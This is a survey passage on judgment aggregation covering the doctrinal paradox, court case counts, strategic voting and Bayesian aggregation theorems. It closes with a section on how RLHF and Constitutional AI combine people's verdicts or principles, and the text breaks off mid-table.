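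List's models assume that every member has the same probabilities. Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, drop this assumption. In their model, an adversary tries to cause the paradox by picking each member's probabilities from a permitted range. The adversary can make the members' leanings arbitrarily similar, but chance then affects each vote independently. The analysis is called "smoothed" because this randomness softens the worst case. Liu and Xia also consider an adversary who tries to prevent the paradox.

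They prove that, in either case, the probability of a paradox is zero, shrinks exponentially as the group grows, shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the group's size, or stays roughly constant. This holds for any number of premises, any logical connection and any quota of votes, under mild assumptions. The number of members holding each view rarely strays far from its average. If the averages are far from producing a contradiction, the probability of one shrinks exponentially. If they lie inside the paradoxical region or on its edge, the probability stays roughly constant. The square-root case arises when the conclusion amounts to a single premise or its negation. The group can then contradict itself only if a vote is exactly tied and it breaks the tie differently for the premise and the conclusion.

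In one of their examples, the permitted range runs from an even split over the four views to a distribution that gives 4 per cent to rejecting both premises and 32 per cent to each of the other views. Throughout this range, each premise has at least even support, and at most 32 per cent of members accept both. Even an adversary trying to avoid the paradox cannot make it rare. The theorem therefore shows that List's large-group results do not depend on identical members, since the average view is what matters. It is less precise than List's work, though, because for an even split it establishes only that the danger does not vanish, whereas List puts it at 25 per cent.

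### Counts from the courts

Courts publish both their votes and their reasons, so they offer the best evidence of how often the two methods conflict in practice. *The Doctrinal Paradox & International Law* (Chilton and Tingley, 2012) quotes Rogers's estimate that the choice between issue and outcome voting may have mattered in well over a hundred US Supreme Court cases, and would certainly have changed the result in twenty or thirty.

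The most systematic search for real cases is a 2014 dissertation by Hitt, which *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* uses as its starting point. Hitt searched the Supreme Court's decisions from 1946 to 2010 for those that had no majority opinion and showed at least one of two signs of a possible paradox. Either the winning side cut across the Court's left–right ordering, or the case raised several legal issues. This produced 155 decisions, which Hitt cut to 146 after reading them, a little over two a year. The number of true paradoxes is probably lower, because *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* counts a case as a dilemma even when a reason lacks majority support because some justices are silent about it, and no majority has rejected it.

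The study then examines how later courts treated such decisions, concentrating on cases like *McDonald*, where a majority agreed on a finding but not on the ground for it. Hitt's list contained five such cases. A search of court records with OpenAI's o3 model, checked by hand, brought the total to sixteen, of which fourteen had usable citation data. GPT-5 classified later citations as positive or negative. Later judges treated the shared finding more favourably than the leading opinion's ground for it in nine of the fourteen cases, and less favourably in three.

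*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* presents this as evidence against Pettit's claim that groups can have minds of their own, because later judges seem to look for what a majority of justices actually believed. The evidence is thin, since the typical difference was small and the shared finding did better than both competing grounds in only seven cases. Besides, Pettit's claim is about groups that collectivise reason, which a court does not do when it counts verdicts. The result does support the more practical point that a finding with five votes remains useful to lower courts even when the justices cannot agree on its basis.

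The law professor David Cohen searched for a narrower type of case, in which a court asks whether to follow a precedent. The court must decide whether the precedent is good law and whether it applies. Friedman and Weymark (2021) explain in *Precedent-Based Judgment Aggregation in the U.S. Supreme Court* how these two questions can produce a paradox. In *Hein v. Freedom from Religion Foundation* (2007), taxpayers wanted to challenge executive branch spending that they thought supported religion. An earlier case, *Flast v. Cohen*, had let taxpayers challenge such spending when Congress authorised it. Four justices thought that *Flast* was good law and covered the new case. Three accepted *Flast* but thought it did not apply, and two thought it applied but was wrong. So majorities thought that *Flast* was good law (seven to two) and that it applied (six to three), yet the taxpayers lost five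 to four.

Cohen searched a legal database for Supreme Court cases without a majority opinion, narrowed them to those whose text suggested that the justices had considered overruling a precedent, and read the remaining cases. He found eleven paradoxes up to 2010. Friedman and Weymark used a similar method for 2010 to 2018. Only one of the nineteen cases without a majority opinion qualified, and whether it counts depends on how one reads a separate opinion by Justice Scalia. But Cohen has a good argument that paradoxes are more common than people had supposed, because a dispute about a precedent always contains two questions, even when it looks like one.

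International courts have received much less attention. Chilton and Tingley counted more than two dozen permanent ones and compiled their voting rules and rates of dissent. They found that the conditions for the paradox exist in these courts, but that there is no established procedure for what judges should do when their opinions justify two results. They describe how the paradox has arisen at the European Court of Human Rights, and they think it could also arise in investment arbitration and on panels that assess scientific evidence. Their evidence shows that the problem is not limited to American courts, but not how often it occurs. They argue that each instance may do more harm than in a national court, because a state that dislikes a confusing ruling can refuse to comply.

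All these counts are selective. A search that begins with cases lacking a majority opinion misses any paradox in cases that have one. Judges also don't have to address every issue. A judge who thinks there was no contract can find for the defendant without saying whether there was a breach, which can hide a paradox. Friedman and Weymark report that Post and Salop found an example in *Hoffman v. Connecticut Department of Income Maintenance* (1989). The published opinions contain no paradox, but they would have contained one if Scalia had given his likely view on an issue he left open. If he had raised the issue in the justices' private discussion, others might have changed their votes and reversed the result.

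Something similar may have happened in France in 1985. Mongin and Ferey suggest that a member of the Constitutional Council drafted a decision about an education law in a way that concealed a paradox. The Council releases its full minutes after 25 years, so such cases are easier to investigate there than in courts that publish only opinions.

Other biases work in the opposite direction. The Supreme Court chooses most of its cases and tends to take hard ones on which judges disagree, so its rate of paradoxes is likely to be higher than an ordinary appeal court's. That rate is very weak evidence of how often paradoxes occur in tenure committees or company boards.

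### Which procedure people prefer

If a group discovers after voting that the two methods conflict, it may have to choose which result to follow. The psychologist Bonnefon studied this choice in *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?*, using cases like this one. Seven judges must decide whether to promote a candidate to a job that requires someone young and trilingual. Four think she is young and four think she is trilingual, but only two think she is both, so she is promoted under premise-based voting but not under conclusion-based voting. Bonnefon found that people tended to favour whichever procedure gave the more lenient outcome.

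In two later experiments, Bonnefon showed that the wording of the judgments also matters. The same vote can be described positively ("four of the seven think she is young") or negatively ("three of the seven think she is not") without changing the logic. Yet changing the wording reversed people's preferences between the procedures, and with them the decision they endorsed. Each participant saw both wordings, so differences between groups of participants cannot explain the reversal.

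These results pose a problem for Kornhauser and Sager's proposal that judges should vote on the method when a paradox comes up. Judges are trained to notice such effects and may resist them better than Bonnefon's participants did. But a committee without that training would be wise to choose both its procedure and the wording of its questions before it knows the votes.

### Voting against a premise one accepts

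Once members know which procedure the group will use, some of them may gain by misreporting their views. In the tenure committee, for example, Member 1 thinks the candidate excels only in teaching, Member 2 only in research, and Member 3 in both. If everyone votes honestly on the premises, she gets tenure, although Members 1 and 2 oppose it.

Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, ask what Member 1 should do if she cares only about the final decision. With the others voting honestly, she has four possible ballots:

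| Member 1's vote on teaching | Member 1's vote on research | Teaching | Research | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no (her honest ballot) | passes 2–1 | passes 2–1 | tenure |
| yes | yes | passes 2–1 | passes 3–0 | tenure |
| no | no | fails 1–2 | passes 2–1 | no tenure |
| no | yes | fails 1–2 | passes 3–0 | no tenure |

Member 1 cannot change the result of the research vote, because Members 2 and 3 already form a majority. But they disagree about teaching, so her vote decides that question. If she votes against the candidate's teaching, even though she admires it, the committee rejects that premise and refuses tenure. Member 2 can get the same result by voting against the candidate's research.

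Member 1 does not need to predict her colleagues' votes. A vote against a premise can only make tenure less likely, so a member who opposes tenure never does worse by voting against both premises. This makes the tactic easier than manipulating the agenda, which requires a chair to guess how everyone will vote. If Members 1 and 2 both use this tactic, the committee officially finds, by two votes to one on each premise, that the candidate is weak in teaching and research, although only one member believes each finding. The candidate can contest these findings, as Pettit wants, but they are not the reasons that decided her case.

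Under conclusion voting, Members 1 and 2 have no reason to misrepresent their views. They think the candidate does not deserve tenure, so they vote against it, and the committee turns her down.

Dietrich and List prove that this holds more generally. If all members care only about the outcome, each has a strategy that serves them at least as well as any alternative, whatever the others do. When members use these strategies, premise voting and conclusion voting give the same verdict. For instance, when a conclusion requires every premise, its supporters vote for all the premises and its opponents vote against them all. Each premise then gets exactly the votes that the conclusion would have got, though these votes can misstate what members believe about the premises. Such votes would also hide the conflict between the methods, which is another reason to distrust low counts of paradoxes.

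Now suppose that Member 1 cares about the committee's findings on teaching and research, and not about whether the candidate gets tenure. If she voted against the candidate's teaching, the committee's finding on teaching would change from one she agrees with to one she rejects, and its finding on research would stay the same, so she should vote honestly. Dietrich and List prove that premise voting always gives members of this kind a reason to be honest. Most people probably care about both the findings and the tenure decision. If Member 1 votes honestly, the committee agrees with her about teaching but not about tenure, and if she lies, the reverse happens. Whether she lies depends on which matters more to her.

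Some defenders of deliberative democracy expect public discussion to make people care about reasons, while economists usually assume that people care about outcomes. Dietrich and List treat this as an empirical question whose answer will vary by setting. Judges have an unusually strong motive to get the premises right. If a judge denies that a contract was valid in order to spare one defendant, she may also release everyone else who signed it, and she may have to defend the finding in a published opinion. Members of a tenure committee who vote by secret ballot have neither worry. Premise voting therefore seems safest where members must put their names to each finding, although *Hoffman* suggests that judges can avoid an inconvenient finding by saying nothing.

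Voters like Member 1 misreport their views to defeat colleagues who disagree and get the committee to adopt their own verdict. The strategic voters in the work on accuracy, by contrast, all want the correct decision and misreport their views to help the group reach it.

### Rules that nobody can manipulate

Dietrich and List separate the opportunity to manipulate from the incentive. A member has an opportunity if submitting a false judgment set would make the group agree with them on some proposition where it otherwise would not. Whether such opportunities exist depends only on the rule, but whether a member takes one depends on what they want.

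They prove that a rule that accepts every profile offers no such opportunities if and only if it is independent and monotonic. Independence has the same meaning as in the impossibility theorems, and a rule is monotonic if extra support for a proposition never makes the group abandon it. These two conditions are enough because, under independence, only votes on tenure can affect the group's judgment on tenure, and under monotonicity, voting for tenure cannot hurt the candidate. So a member who favours tenure can do no better than vote for it.

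Conclusion voting meets both conditions, independence and monotonicity. Premise voting meets them on the premises but not on the conclusion, which let Member 1 manipulate the result. Distance-based and sequential rules also violate independence, so they can be manipulated in some profiles.

Dietrich and List prove that on a richly connected agenda, such as the contract case with the rule itself up for a vote, only a dictatorship prevents all manipulation while accepting every profile and always giving complete and consistent judgments. They add only the mild requirement that the group be able to accept or reject any proposition that is open to doubt. The result is a counterpart of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that every non-dictatorial way of choosing a winner from three or more options is sometimes open to strategic voting.

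The ways around the List–Pettit theorem also prevent manipulation, with the same drawbacks. Supermajority rules are safe from manipulation, and so is simple majority voting if the members can be ordered from left to right by their views. Conclusion voting is safe because it leaves the premises undecided.

Even these rules prevent strategic voting only by members who want the group's judgments to match their own. Dietrich and List imagine an oil company owner who believes that carbon dioxide emissions cause global warming, but whose taxes will rise if the group says so. The owner will vote against that belief under both premise and conclusion voting, and would do so even if no one else had a vote.

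## When some premises are facts and others are values

Many decisions depend on both facts and values. Whether a country should tax carbon dioxide emissions depends on whether they cause global warming, which is a question of fact, and on how much people think it is worth giving up to limit the warming. The three workers have to judge whether the guard against electrocution works and whether they can bear the loss of pay. In an example of Nehring's, a committee considering a new genetically engineered drug asks whether it is safe, effective and ethical.

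When a decision depends on both facts and values, the group has a reason to vote on the premises. Questions about the drug's safety and effectiveness have correct answers, so the committee can run tests, consult a toxicologist and treat its members' votes as evidence. None of this settles whether the drug is ethical, which members can debate separately. If they vote only on the drug itself, the result doesn't show whether a member who voted "no" misread the safety data or had a moral objection, although better data would change only the first kind of vote.

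Premise voting can also give people what they would choose if they knew the facts. Of the three workers, only worker 3 opposes the guard because of a value premise, the loss of pay. Suppose that danger and effectiveness are purely factual, and that the majority is right to accept both. If all three workers knew the facts, workers 1 and 2 would want the guard and outvote worker 3. Voting on the premises gives the same result, even though all three workers currently oppose the guard. The same holds for any decision that requires some factual premises and a single value premise, as long as the majority gets the facts right. Informed members all vote no if a required factual premise is false, and otherwise vote according to their values.

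A small group may well get the facts wrong, however. As in the contract case, if each worker has a 60 per cent chance of judging each fact correctly and the group accepts both by two votes to one, there is only a 36 per cent chance that both are true. The argument also fails when there are two value premises, because informed members can still split over them, as the judges do in the contract case.

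It is less clear what a vote on a value premise achieves. If value judgments can be correct regardless of what anyone thinks, a majority could be evidence about values too. But nobody can check a person's record on such questions the way they can check an engineer's, so there is little reason to assume members are right more than half the time. If value judgments cannot be correct or incorrect, the jury theorem does not apply to them, and a vote is just a fair way to settle a disagreement. List compares the accuracy of the two procedures only for matters of fact. The right answer may also differ from person to person, as it does when each worker judges whether the loss of pay is bearable.

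Members may also be unable to judge the value premise without the factual one. A worker might give up the pay rise for a guard that will certainly work, but not for one that will probably work. A yes-or-no ballot cannot record this distinction, so a natural alternative is to ask members for numbers.

### Averaging probabilities and values

Suppose a committee of two is considering a measure that costs 0.25 and brings a gain only if it works. Each member estimates the probability that it will work and the value of the gain, on the same scale as the cost. A member supports the measure if the expected gain, which is the probability times the value, is greater than the cost.

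| | Probability that it works | Value if it works | Expected gain | Adopt at a cost of 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | no |
| Member 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | no |
| Average of each premise | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.3025 | yes |

Member 1 is nearly sure that the measure will work, but would not pay 0.25 for the gain even if it were certain. Member 2 would gladly pay for the gain but doubts that the measure will deliver it. If the committee multiplies the average probability by the average value, it adopts a measure that both members oppose. In *Agents in Discord*, Metschl traces such examples to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who described a panel of experts like this in 1968.

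This happens because the product of two averages differs from the average of two products. With two members, the difference is the gap between their probabilities times the gap between their values, divided by four, which here is 0.7 × 0.7 ÷ 4 = 0.1225. Pooling raises the measure's figure when the more confident member values the gain less, and lowers it when that member values the gain more. But a measure that every member supports can never fail under pooling, because the pooled figure is always at least as high as the lowest member's.

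*A quantitative discursive dilemma* (Claussen and Røisland, 2007), a working paper for Norway's central bank, extended Pettit's dilemma to numerical estimates. It showed that whether a group's estimates can be consistent with one another depends on the function that connects them. If the committee members were estimating a benefit and a cost and deciding by the difference, averaging would create no inconsistency, because the difference between the averages equals the average difference. But a probability and a value have to be multiplied, and the product of the averages can differ from the average product.

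Geometric means would stop Nehring's trustees from investing, but they work here only if the committee accepts probabilities that do not add up to 100 per cent. They give about 0.42 for each premise and an expected gain of 0.18, so the committee would reject the measure. But the members' probabilities of failure are 0.1 and 0.8, which have a geometric mean of 0.28, so the committee would think success 42 per cent likely and failure 28 per cent likely. If it scales these up to 60 and 40 per cent, the expected gain rises to about 0.255, and the committee adopts the measure.

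### Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem

No reasonable formula gives an acceptable answer in every case. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, studied groups that try to decide as a Bayesian individual would. A Bayesian gives each state of the world a probability and, independently, each outcome a numerical value, or utility, then chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

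Hylland and Zeckhauser assume that the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on its members' values. They also assume that the group adopts its members' beliefs when all of them hold the same ones, and that it respects unanimous preferences (the Pareto principle). They prove that under these assumptions the group's beliefs must be those of one member, a dictator.

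A bet shows why a compromise fails. Suppose there are two prizes, one that only member 1 cares about and one that only member 2 cares about. Under the bet, member 1 wins her prize if the measure works, and member 2 wins his if it fails. The alternative is a lottery that gives each of them a 70 per cent chance of their own prize. Both prefer the bet, since member 1 thinks the measure has a 90 per cent chance of working and member 2 thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of failing. But if the committee adopts their average probability of 0.55 that the measure works, it must conclude that the bet gives member 1 a 55 per cent chance and member 2 a 45 per cent chance. It will then choose the lottery, however much weight it gives to each member's values, even though both members prefer the bet.

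Similar bets rule out every other compromise. To always agree with its members, the committee would have to use member 1's probabilities for what matters to her and member 2's for what matters to him. No single set of probabilities can do that unless the members have the same probabilities.

### Mongin's theorems

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved that a group cannot escape the theorem just by giving up the separate pooling of beliefs and values, which is the Bayesian counterpart of premise voting. He assumed that people's preferences between uncertain options satisfy the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, so that each person chooses as if maximising expected utility, with definite probabilities and utilities. He required the group's preferences to satisfy the same axioms and to respect unanimity, but he did not restrict how the group forms them.

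If the group only has to adopt strict preferences that all its members share, the result is a form of dictatorship. Metschl explains that one member's utilities become the group's when no member's probabilities are a weighted average of the others', and one member's probabilities become the group's when no member's utilities are a mixture of the others'. If the group must also side with any member who has a preference when the rest are indifferent, no solution exists, because even a dictatorship ignores the other members whenever the dictator is indifferent.

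In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin imagines an insurer who consults a panel of experts about which version of a new policy to sell. The insurer does not know how to find out the experts' probabilities and asks only which versions they prefer. The same difficulty arises if the insurer wants a Bayesian ranking that respects the panel's unanimous preferences, even though nobody asked the experts for their reasons.

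### How these results differ from the discursive dilemma

In both problems, each member reasons correctly, but combining their reasons gives the group a verdict that its members reject. Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem is closest to Dietrich and Mongin's result on combining premise and conclusion voting. In both results, a group that decides its premises separately and never overrules a unanimous verdict must have a dictator.

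The Bayesian results require a group only to respect unanimous preferences, not to follow majorities or treat all propositions alike, as majority voting does in the contract case. Degrees of belief and value also make it easier to overrule a unanimous group. This takes at least three premises with yes-or-no majority votes, but only one probability and one value in the committee of two.

Another difference is that the Bayesian theorems apply only when members disagree about both facts and values. If members share values, the group can average their probabilities for every event, including combinations of events, and it will never overrule a unanimous preference. In the contract case, suppose the court counts each "yes" as a probability of 1 and each "no" as 0. The average probability is two thirds for the contract, two thirds for the breach and one third for both. These figures are consistent,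 and the court would find for the defendant. If members instead share probabilities, the group can respect unanimity by using a weighted sum of their utilities, as the economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955.

Nehring points out that if the group averages the probability of a combination directly, its verdict no longer rests on its view of the premises. The one-third probability that both premises hold does not follow from the two-thirds probability of each. That is why his own impossibility result, in which the group pools each premise separately, needs no disagreement about values.

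List and Pettit's theorem is about rules that must work for every profile, and a court may go for years without a paradoxical case. Mongin's theorem is about one fixed set of opinions. If two Bayesians have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, Savage's axioms guarantee that they agree on infinitely many bets for opposite reasons. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) constructs such a bet from an event that one person thinks likelier than not and the other thinks less likely than not. Each person gets their preferred outcome in the case they expect.

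### Should the group respect such agreement?

Mongin responds by giving up the Pareto principle for cases of spurious unanimity. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Some expect the bridge to sweep away their traditional way of life, which they dislike. The rest love that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. An international organisation is willing to pay for the bridge, but Mongin thinks it should not base its case on the residents' agreement, because a preference is not in itself a reason for an outsider to act, and the reasons behind these preferences conflict. He concludes only that the agreement does not settle the question, not that the organisation should refuse.

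Mongin extends this to cases in which everyone knows what will happen. Suppose the bridge will certainly end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants only the first effect and the other wants only the second, but both accept the package. His argument seems to go too far here, because nobody is mistaken about what they are getting, and people often strike bargains like this.

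Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler limit the Pareto principle to options whose outcomes everyone considers equally probable. Metschl describes their example of two gentlemen who agree to a duel because each is 90 per cent sure of winning. The restricted principle does not require society to respect this agreement. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler prove that, under this restriction, society's probabilities and utilities are weighted combinations of those of its members. The committee may therefore average its members' views on the premises and adopt the measure.

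Metschl also describes a test by the philosopher Isaac Levi, in which members keep their own values but try out one another's probabilities. An agreement counts only if it survives this change. The two members' agreement to reject the measure fails the test. With member 2's probability, member 1 would expect a gain of only 0.04 and still reject the measure, but with member 1's probability, member 2 would expect a gain of 0.81 and accept it.

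These arguments show that the committee is free to adopt the measure, but not that it should. At the average value of 0.55, the measure is worth its cost only if its chance of working is above about 45 per cent. Member 1's estimate is well above that and member 2's is well below, so the committee would do better to find out which estimate is more accurate than to average them.

Averaging can mislead a group even about a shared belief. In another of Mongin's examples, an urn holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer then asks each whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who drew a white ball expects that the other drew a black one, and says odd. If both say odd, the observer can infer that both drew white balls, so the number is even.

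*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) shows that a group's decision can also depend on whether it pools its members' beliefs before or after they learn new information. In his version of the duel, the second gentleman may have a superior weapon. A group that averages the two men's probabilities and utilities opposes the duel, though both men want it. Both then learn that the second gentleman does not have the weapon. If the group updates its earlier averaged probabilities, it favours the duel, with an expected utility of 0.08. If it averages the men's updated probabilities instead, it still opposes the duel, with an expected utility of −0.19.

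Dietrich proves that, given continuity and a minimal respect for unanimity, the only rules that avoid this take a weighted sum of utilities and a weighted geometric mean of probabilities, with the probabilities then rescaled to add up to 1. With equal weights, the committee gets a 60 per cent chance that the measure works and an expected gain of 0.33, so it still adopts the measure.

The same diagnosis applies to people with imprecise beliefs, who may be unable to compare some options. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, study a principle that respects unanimity and takes account of unexpressed opinions. The principle usually leads to dictatorship over tastes. They attribute this to spurious unanimity, which can arise even when people share the same range of probabilities, and show that a weaker principle allows new ways of pooling beliefs.

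### Pooling the verdicts instead

The committee's members may still object to paying for something neither of them wants. Nehring gives two arguments for respecting their agreement when they decide for themselves. First, rational people can differ about probabilities, so the disagreement does not show that anyone has made a mistake that the group should correct. Second, even if someone has, people are entitled to make their own mistakes. He adds that members who know each other's views and still disagree will also disagree with the group's probability. Member 1 thinks 0.55 is too low, and member 2 thinks it is too high.

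Such a committee can average its members' expected gains instead. Both are 0.18 here, so the average is 0.18 and the committee rejects the measure. This method never overrules a unanimous verdict, because if every member's figure is below the cost, the average is too. It is the numerical version of conclusion voting and has the same drawback, because the committee forms no view on whether the measure will work. In the bet over the two prizes, the committee acts as if the measure were 90 per cent likely to work when member 1's prize is at stake and 20 per cent likely when member 2's is.

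The committee's choices still form a consistent ranking. Mongin shows that the Bayesian paradox disappears if the value of an outcome can depend on the state of the world, as money may matter less to someone who is about to die. But then a person's choices no longer reveal their probabilities. Member 1's refusal fits a probability of 0.9 and a value of 0.2 as well as it fits a probability of 0.2 and a value of 0.9. Further choices cannot determine which pair is correct, because a change in the values can always make up for a change in the probability. Similarly, a group that pools verdicts has a ranking, but there is no single way to divide it into beliefs and values.

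This is also a problem for premise voting, which assumes that each member can separate factual beliefs from values. One proposed solution is to ask people what they would choose if they held some stipulated probability. This makes their actual beliefs identifiable, but Mongin finds that the impossibility results return, though under stronger assumptions and only for some states of the world. He also suspects that people may not be able to make sense of the question.

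A committee that spends its members' money may not need beliefs of its own, but lacking them would be a serious failing in the drug committee, which has to tell patients whether it thinks the drug is safe. Hedden's *Reasons, Coherence, and Group Rationality* proposes instead that a group's attitudes should depend on the group's reasons and not on its members' attitudes. For beliefs, those reasons are evidence, so the drug committee should ask what the trial data support instead of averaging its members' opinions. That seems right for questions of fact, although the members still have to interpret the data and may disagree. The proposal is harder to apply to the ethical premise, because it is unclear what the group's reasons would be if they did not come from its members' values.

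## AI systems that combine reasons or verdicts

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to write by predicting text. Developers then train them to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. People disagree about which requests are harmful, so this second stage has to combine many people's judgments. There are two main ways to do this.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback pools people's verdicts without requiring them to give reasons. People see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

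The other method is to write principles down. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write a list of principles called a constitution, and a language model judges which of two answers fits a principle better. Graders use rubrics, which list the criteria for a good answer, in a similar way. If the principles come from many people, this method pools something closer to premises.

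Suppose three people help decide how a chatbot should respond when someone asks how to open a common door lock without the key. They agree that it should refuse if and only if two conditions hold: an explanation would help burglars, and that harm, if real, would outweigh the benefit to people who have locked themselves out.

| | Would it help burglars? | Would that outweigh the benefit? | Refuse? |
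|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | yes | no | no |
| Person 2 | no | yes | no |
| Person 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes (2–1) | yes (2–1) | no (2–1) |

If the three compare an explanation with a refusal, two of them pick the explanation, and training on their choices makes the chatbot explain. If they vote on the two questions and the developers write the results into a constitution, a chatbot that follows it refuses. This case is hypothetical, and the result comes from voting theory.

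*Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) explains that in premise-based voting the group infers the conclusion from the premises. When a language model follows a constitution, the model has to infer an answer from the principles. A court's deduction of liability from a contract and a breach is easy to check, but the model's inference is much harder to check.

### What training on comparisons counts

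The usual reward model assumes that the chance of someone preferring one answer to another is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the first answer's score minus the second's. Two of the three people prefer the explanation, so the best fit is a difference of about 0.69, which makes the chance two thirds.

The next step, training the chatbot to earn high scores, can turn this modest lead into near certainty. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys work that treats such training as a way of combining preferences, and gives a formula for its ideal result. Training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(βd), where d is the difference between their scores and β is how strongly the developers push the chatbot towards high scores. In the lock example, the odds of an explanation double if β is 1 and rise 1,024-fold if β is 10. In the second case,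 the chatbot behaves much as if the vote had been unanimous.

With more than two answers, the winner can depend on how the developers combine people's choices. Suppose five people consider a plain explanation, a cautious one that first suggests calling a locksmith, and a refusal. Three rank the answers in that order. The other two put the cautious explanation first, the refusal second and the plain explanation last.

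Halpern and colleagues show that a fully flexible reward model trained on unlimited data ranks answers by the Borda rule. An answer's Borda score is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The cautious explanation scores 70 per cent, because 40 per cent prefer it to the plain one and everyone prefers it to a refusal. The plain explanation scores 60 per cent and the refusal 20 per cent. But many developers first replace the individual choices on each pair with the majority's choice. The model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. The plain explanation comes first under this rule because it beats each of the others by three votes to two.

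The Borda rule is also sensitive to near-copies, which language models produce easily. If the list contains four versions of the cautious explanation, all equally liked, each version's score falls to 58 per cent and the plain explanation wins with 60. So verdict pooling has its own agenda problem, because the result depends on which answers people compare.

### Learning principles from people's reasons

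An unexplained choice between two answers can fit many different reasons. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both answers politely ask what this means, and the annotator, a person who rates answers, chose the longer one. The annotator wrote that the other answer seemed a little snarky and that asking the user to rephrase "in English" was dismissive, but the choice alone might suggest a principle in favour of detail.

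Bell and colleagues compared two ways of building a constitution of ten principles. In the existing method, Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model infers principles from people's choices alone and keeps those that best predict the choices. Their new method, Grounded Constitutional AI, takes half its principles from the reasons annotators wrote for their choices and half from a separate survey in which people described how AI should behave in general. A language model rewrites each statement as a principle, and the method groups similar principles, summarises each group and keeps the highest-scoring summaries.

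Fifty-one people compared the two constitutions. For their own use, 41 preferred the one based on reasons and survey statements, and 10 preferred the one from the existing method. For governing AI across the United States, the split was 40 to 10, with one tie. Another 50 people rated principles from both lists one at a time, without seeing either list whole, and agreed with the two sets about equally. Ratings did not differ significantly on six of seven qualities, but the existing method's principles scored higher on fairness.

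This resembles a discursive dilemma in that a verdict on the whole does not follow from the ratings of the parts. It differs in that no rule connects the ten principles to a verdict on the constitution, and different people did the two tasks. A simpler explanation is that a list of individually popular principles can leave out something important. All 70 written explanations that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new constitution.

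The study does not show how much of this preference came from asking annotators for their reasons, because the new method also added the survey. The survey probably mattered a great deal. Fairness came up in 11.5 per cent of the survey statements but in only 0.7 per cent of the reasons annotators gave for particular choices. People seem to name different concerns when explaining a verdict than when asked for principles, so a developer who wants to pool premises has to decide which to ask for.

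The constitutions also affected behaviour. Bell and colleagues trained two copies of a small language model, one on each constitution, and gave both 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The researchers coded the answers themselves and found harmful or violent suggestions in 11 per cent of those from the model with the new constitution, compared with 37 per cent of those from the other model.

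A computer scored and selected the principles in both constitutions, without a vote, before the people they are meant to represent had seen them. Bell and colleagues therefore insist that such a constitution is only a candidate for people to discuss and ratify. Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier project from 2024, came closer to premise voting by letting participants propose principles and vote on them. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, want collective decisions at every stage of development, including whether to build a system, what data to use and what to train it to do. They add that people should decide democratically how much weight each group's preferences carry. That would settle who chooses the premises, but it would require another vote.

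### Principles that have weights

The analogy with premise voting fails when principles are applied to behaviour. A contract and a breach together settle liability, but "be helpful" and "avoid harm" often favour different answers, and neither settles the matter alone. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) uses Dworkin's distinction between rules, which apply in an all-or-nothing way, and principles, which have weight. People who vote for a list of principles have usually not voted on the weights. In Anthropic's description of its original method, the model draws one principle each time it compares two answers, rather than deducing a verdict from the whole list.

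Buyl and colleagues measured how often principles leave the verdict open. They took two public datasets in which people had compared answers for safety, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge which answer each of 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI favoured. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 per cent of cases, and in the rest they either agreed or favoured neither answer.

When the principles agreed on an answer, human annotators still chose the other one 28.9 per cent of the time in one dataset and 14.4 per cent in the other. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which may be unfair, because GPT-4o may have misapplied a principle or the annotators may have cared about something the principles left out. In either case, a constitution made of these principles would have produced different behaviour than the annotators' verdicts would.

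They also worked out how each annotator, human or machine, ranked the principles when they conflicted, and counted the pairs of principles that two annotators ranked in opposite order. The reward models they trained on the human choices differed from the humans on 14 to 21 per cent of pairs. In the first dataset, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed from the humans on about 36 per cent, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 on 53 per cent, about as many as a random ranking would. In the second dataset, these three models differed on only 16 to 25 per cent. Newer models may do better, but the study shows that people can agree with a model on every principle and still not get the behaviour they expected. This weakens the argument that relying on premises makes answers easier to contest, because someone who objects to an answer can read the principles but not the priorities the model gives them.

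Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that training can fail to give a higher reward to an answer that does better than another on every principle. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) treat each principle as a voter that ranks answers, and ask when training respects this kind of unanimity.

The simplest example has one principle and three answers. With illustrative numbers, suppose that each answer has two features, and that the principle multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 1 and adds the results:

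| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Score under the principle | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
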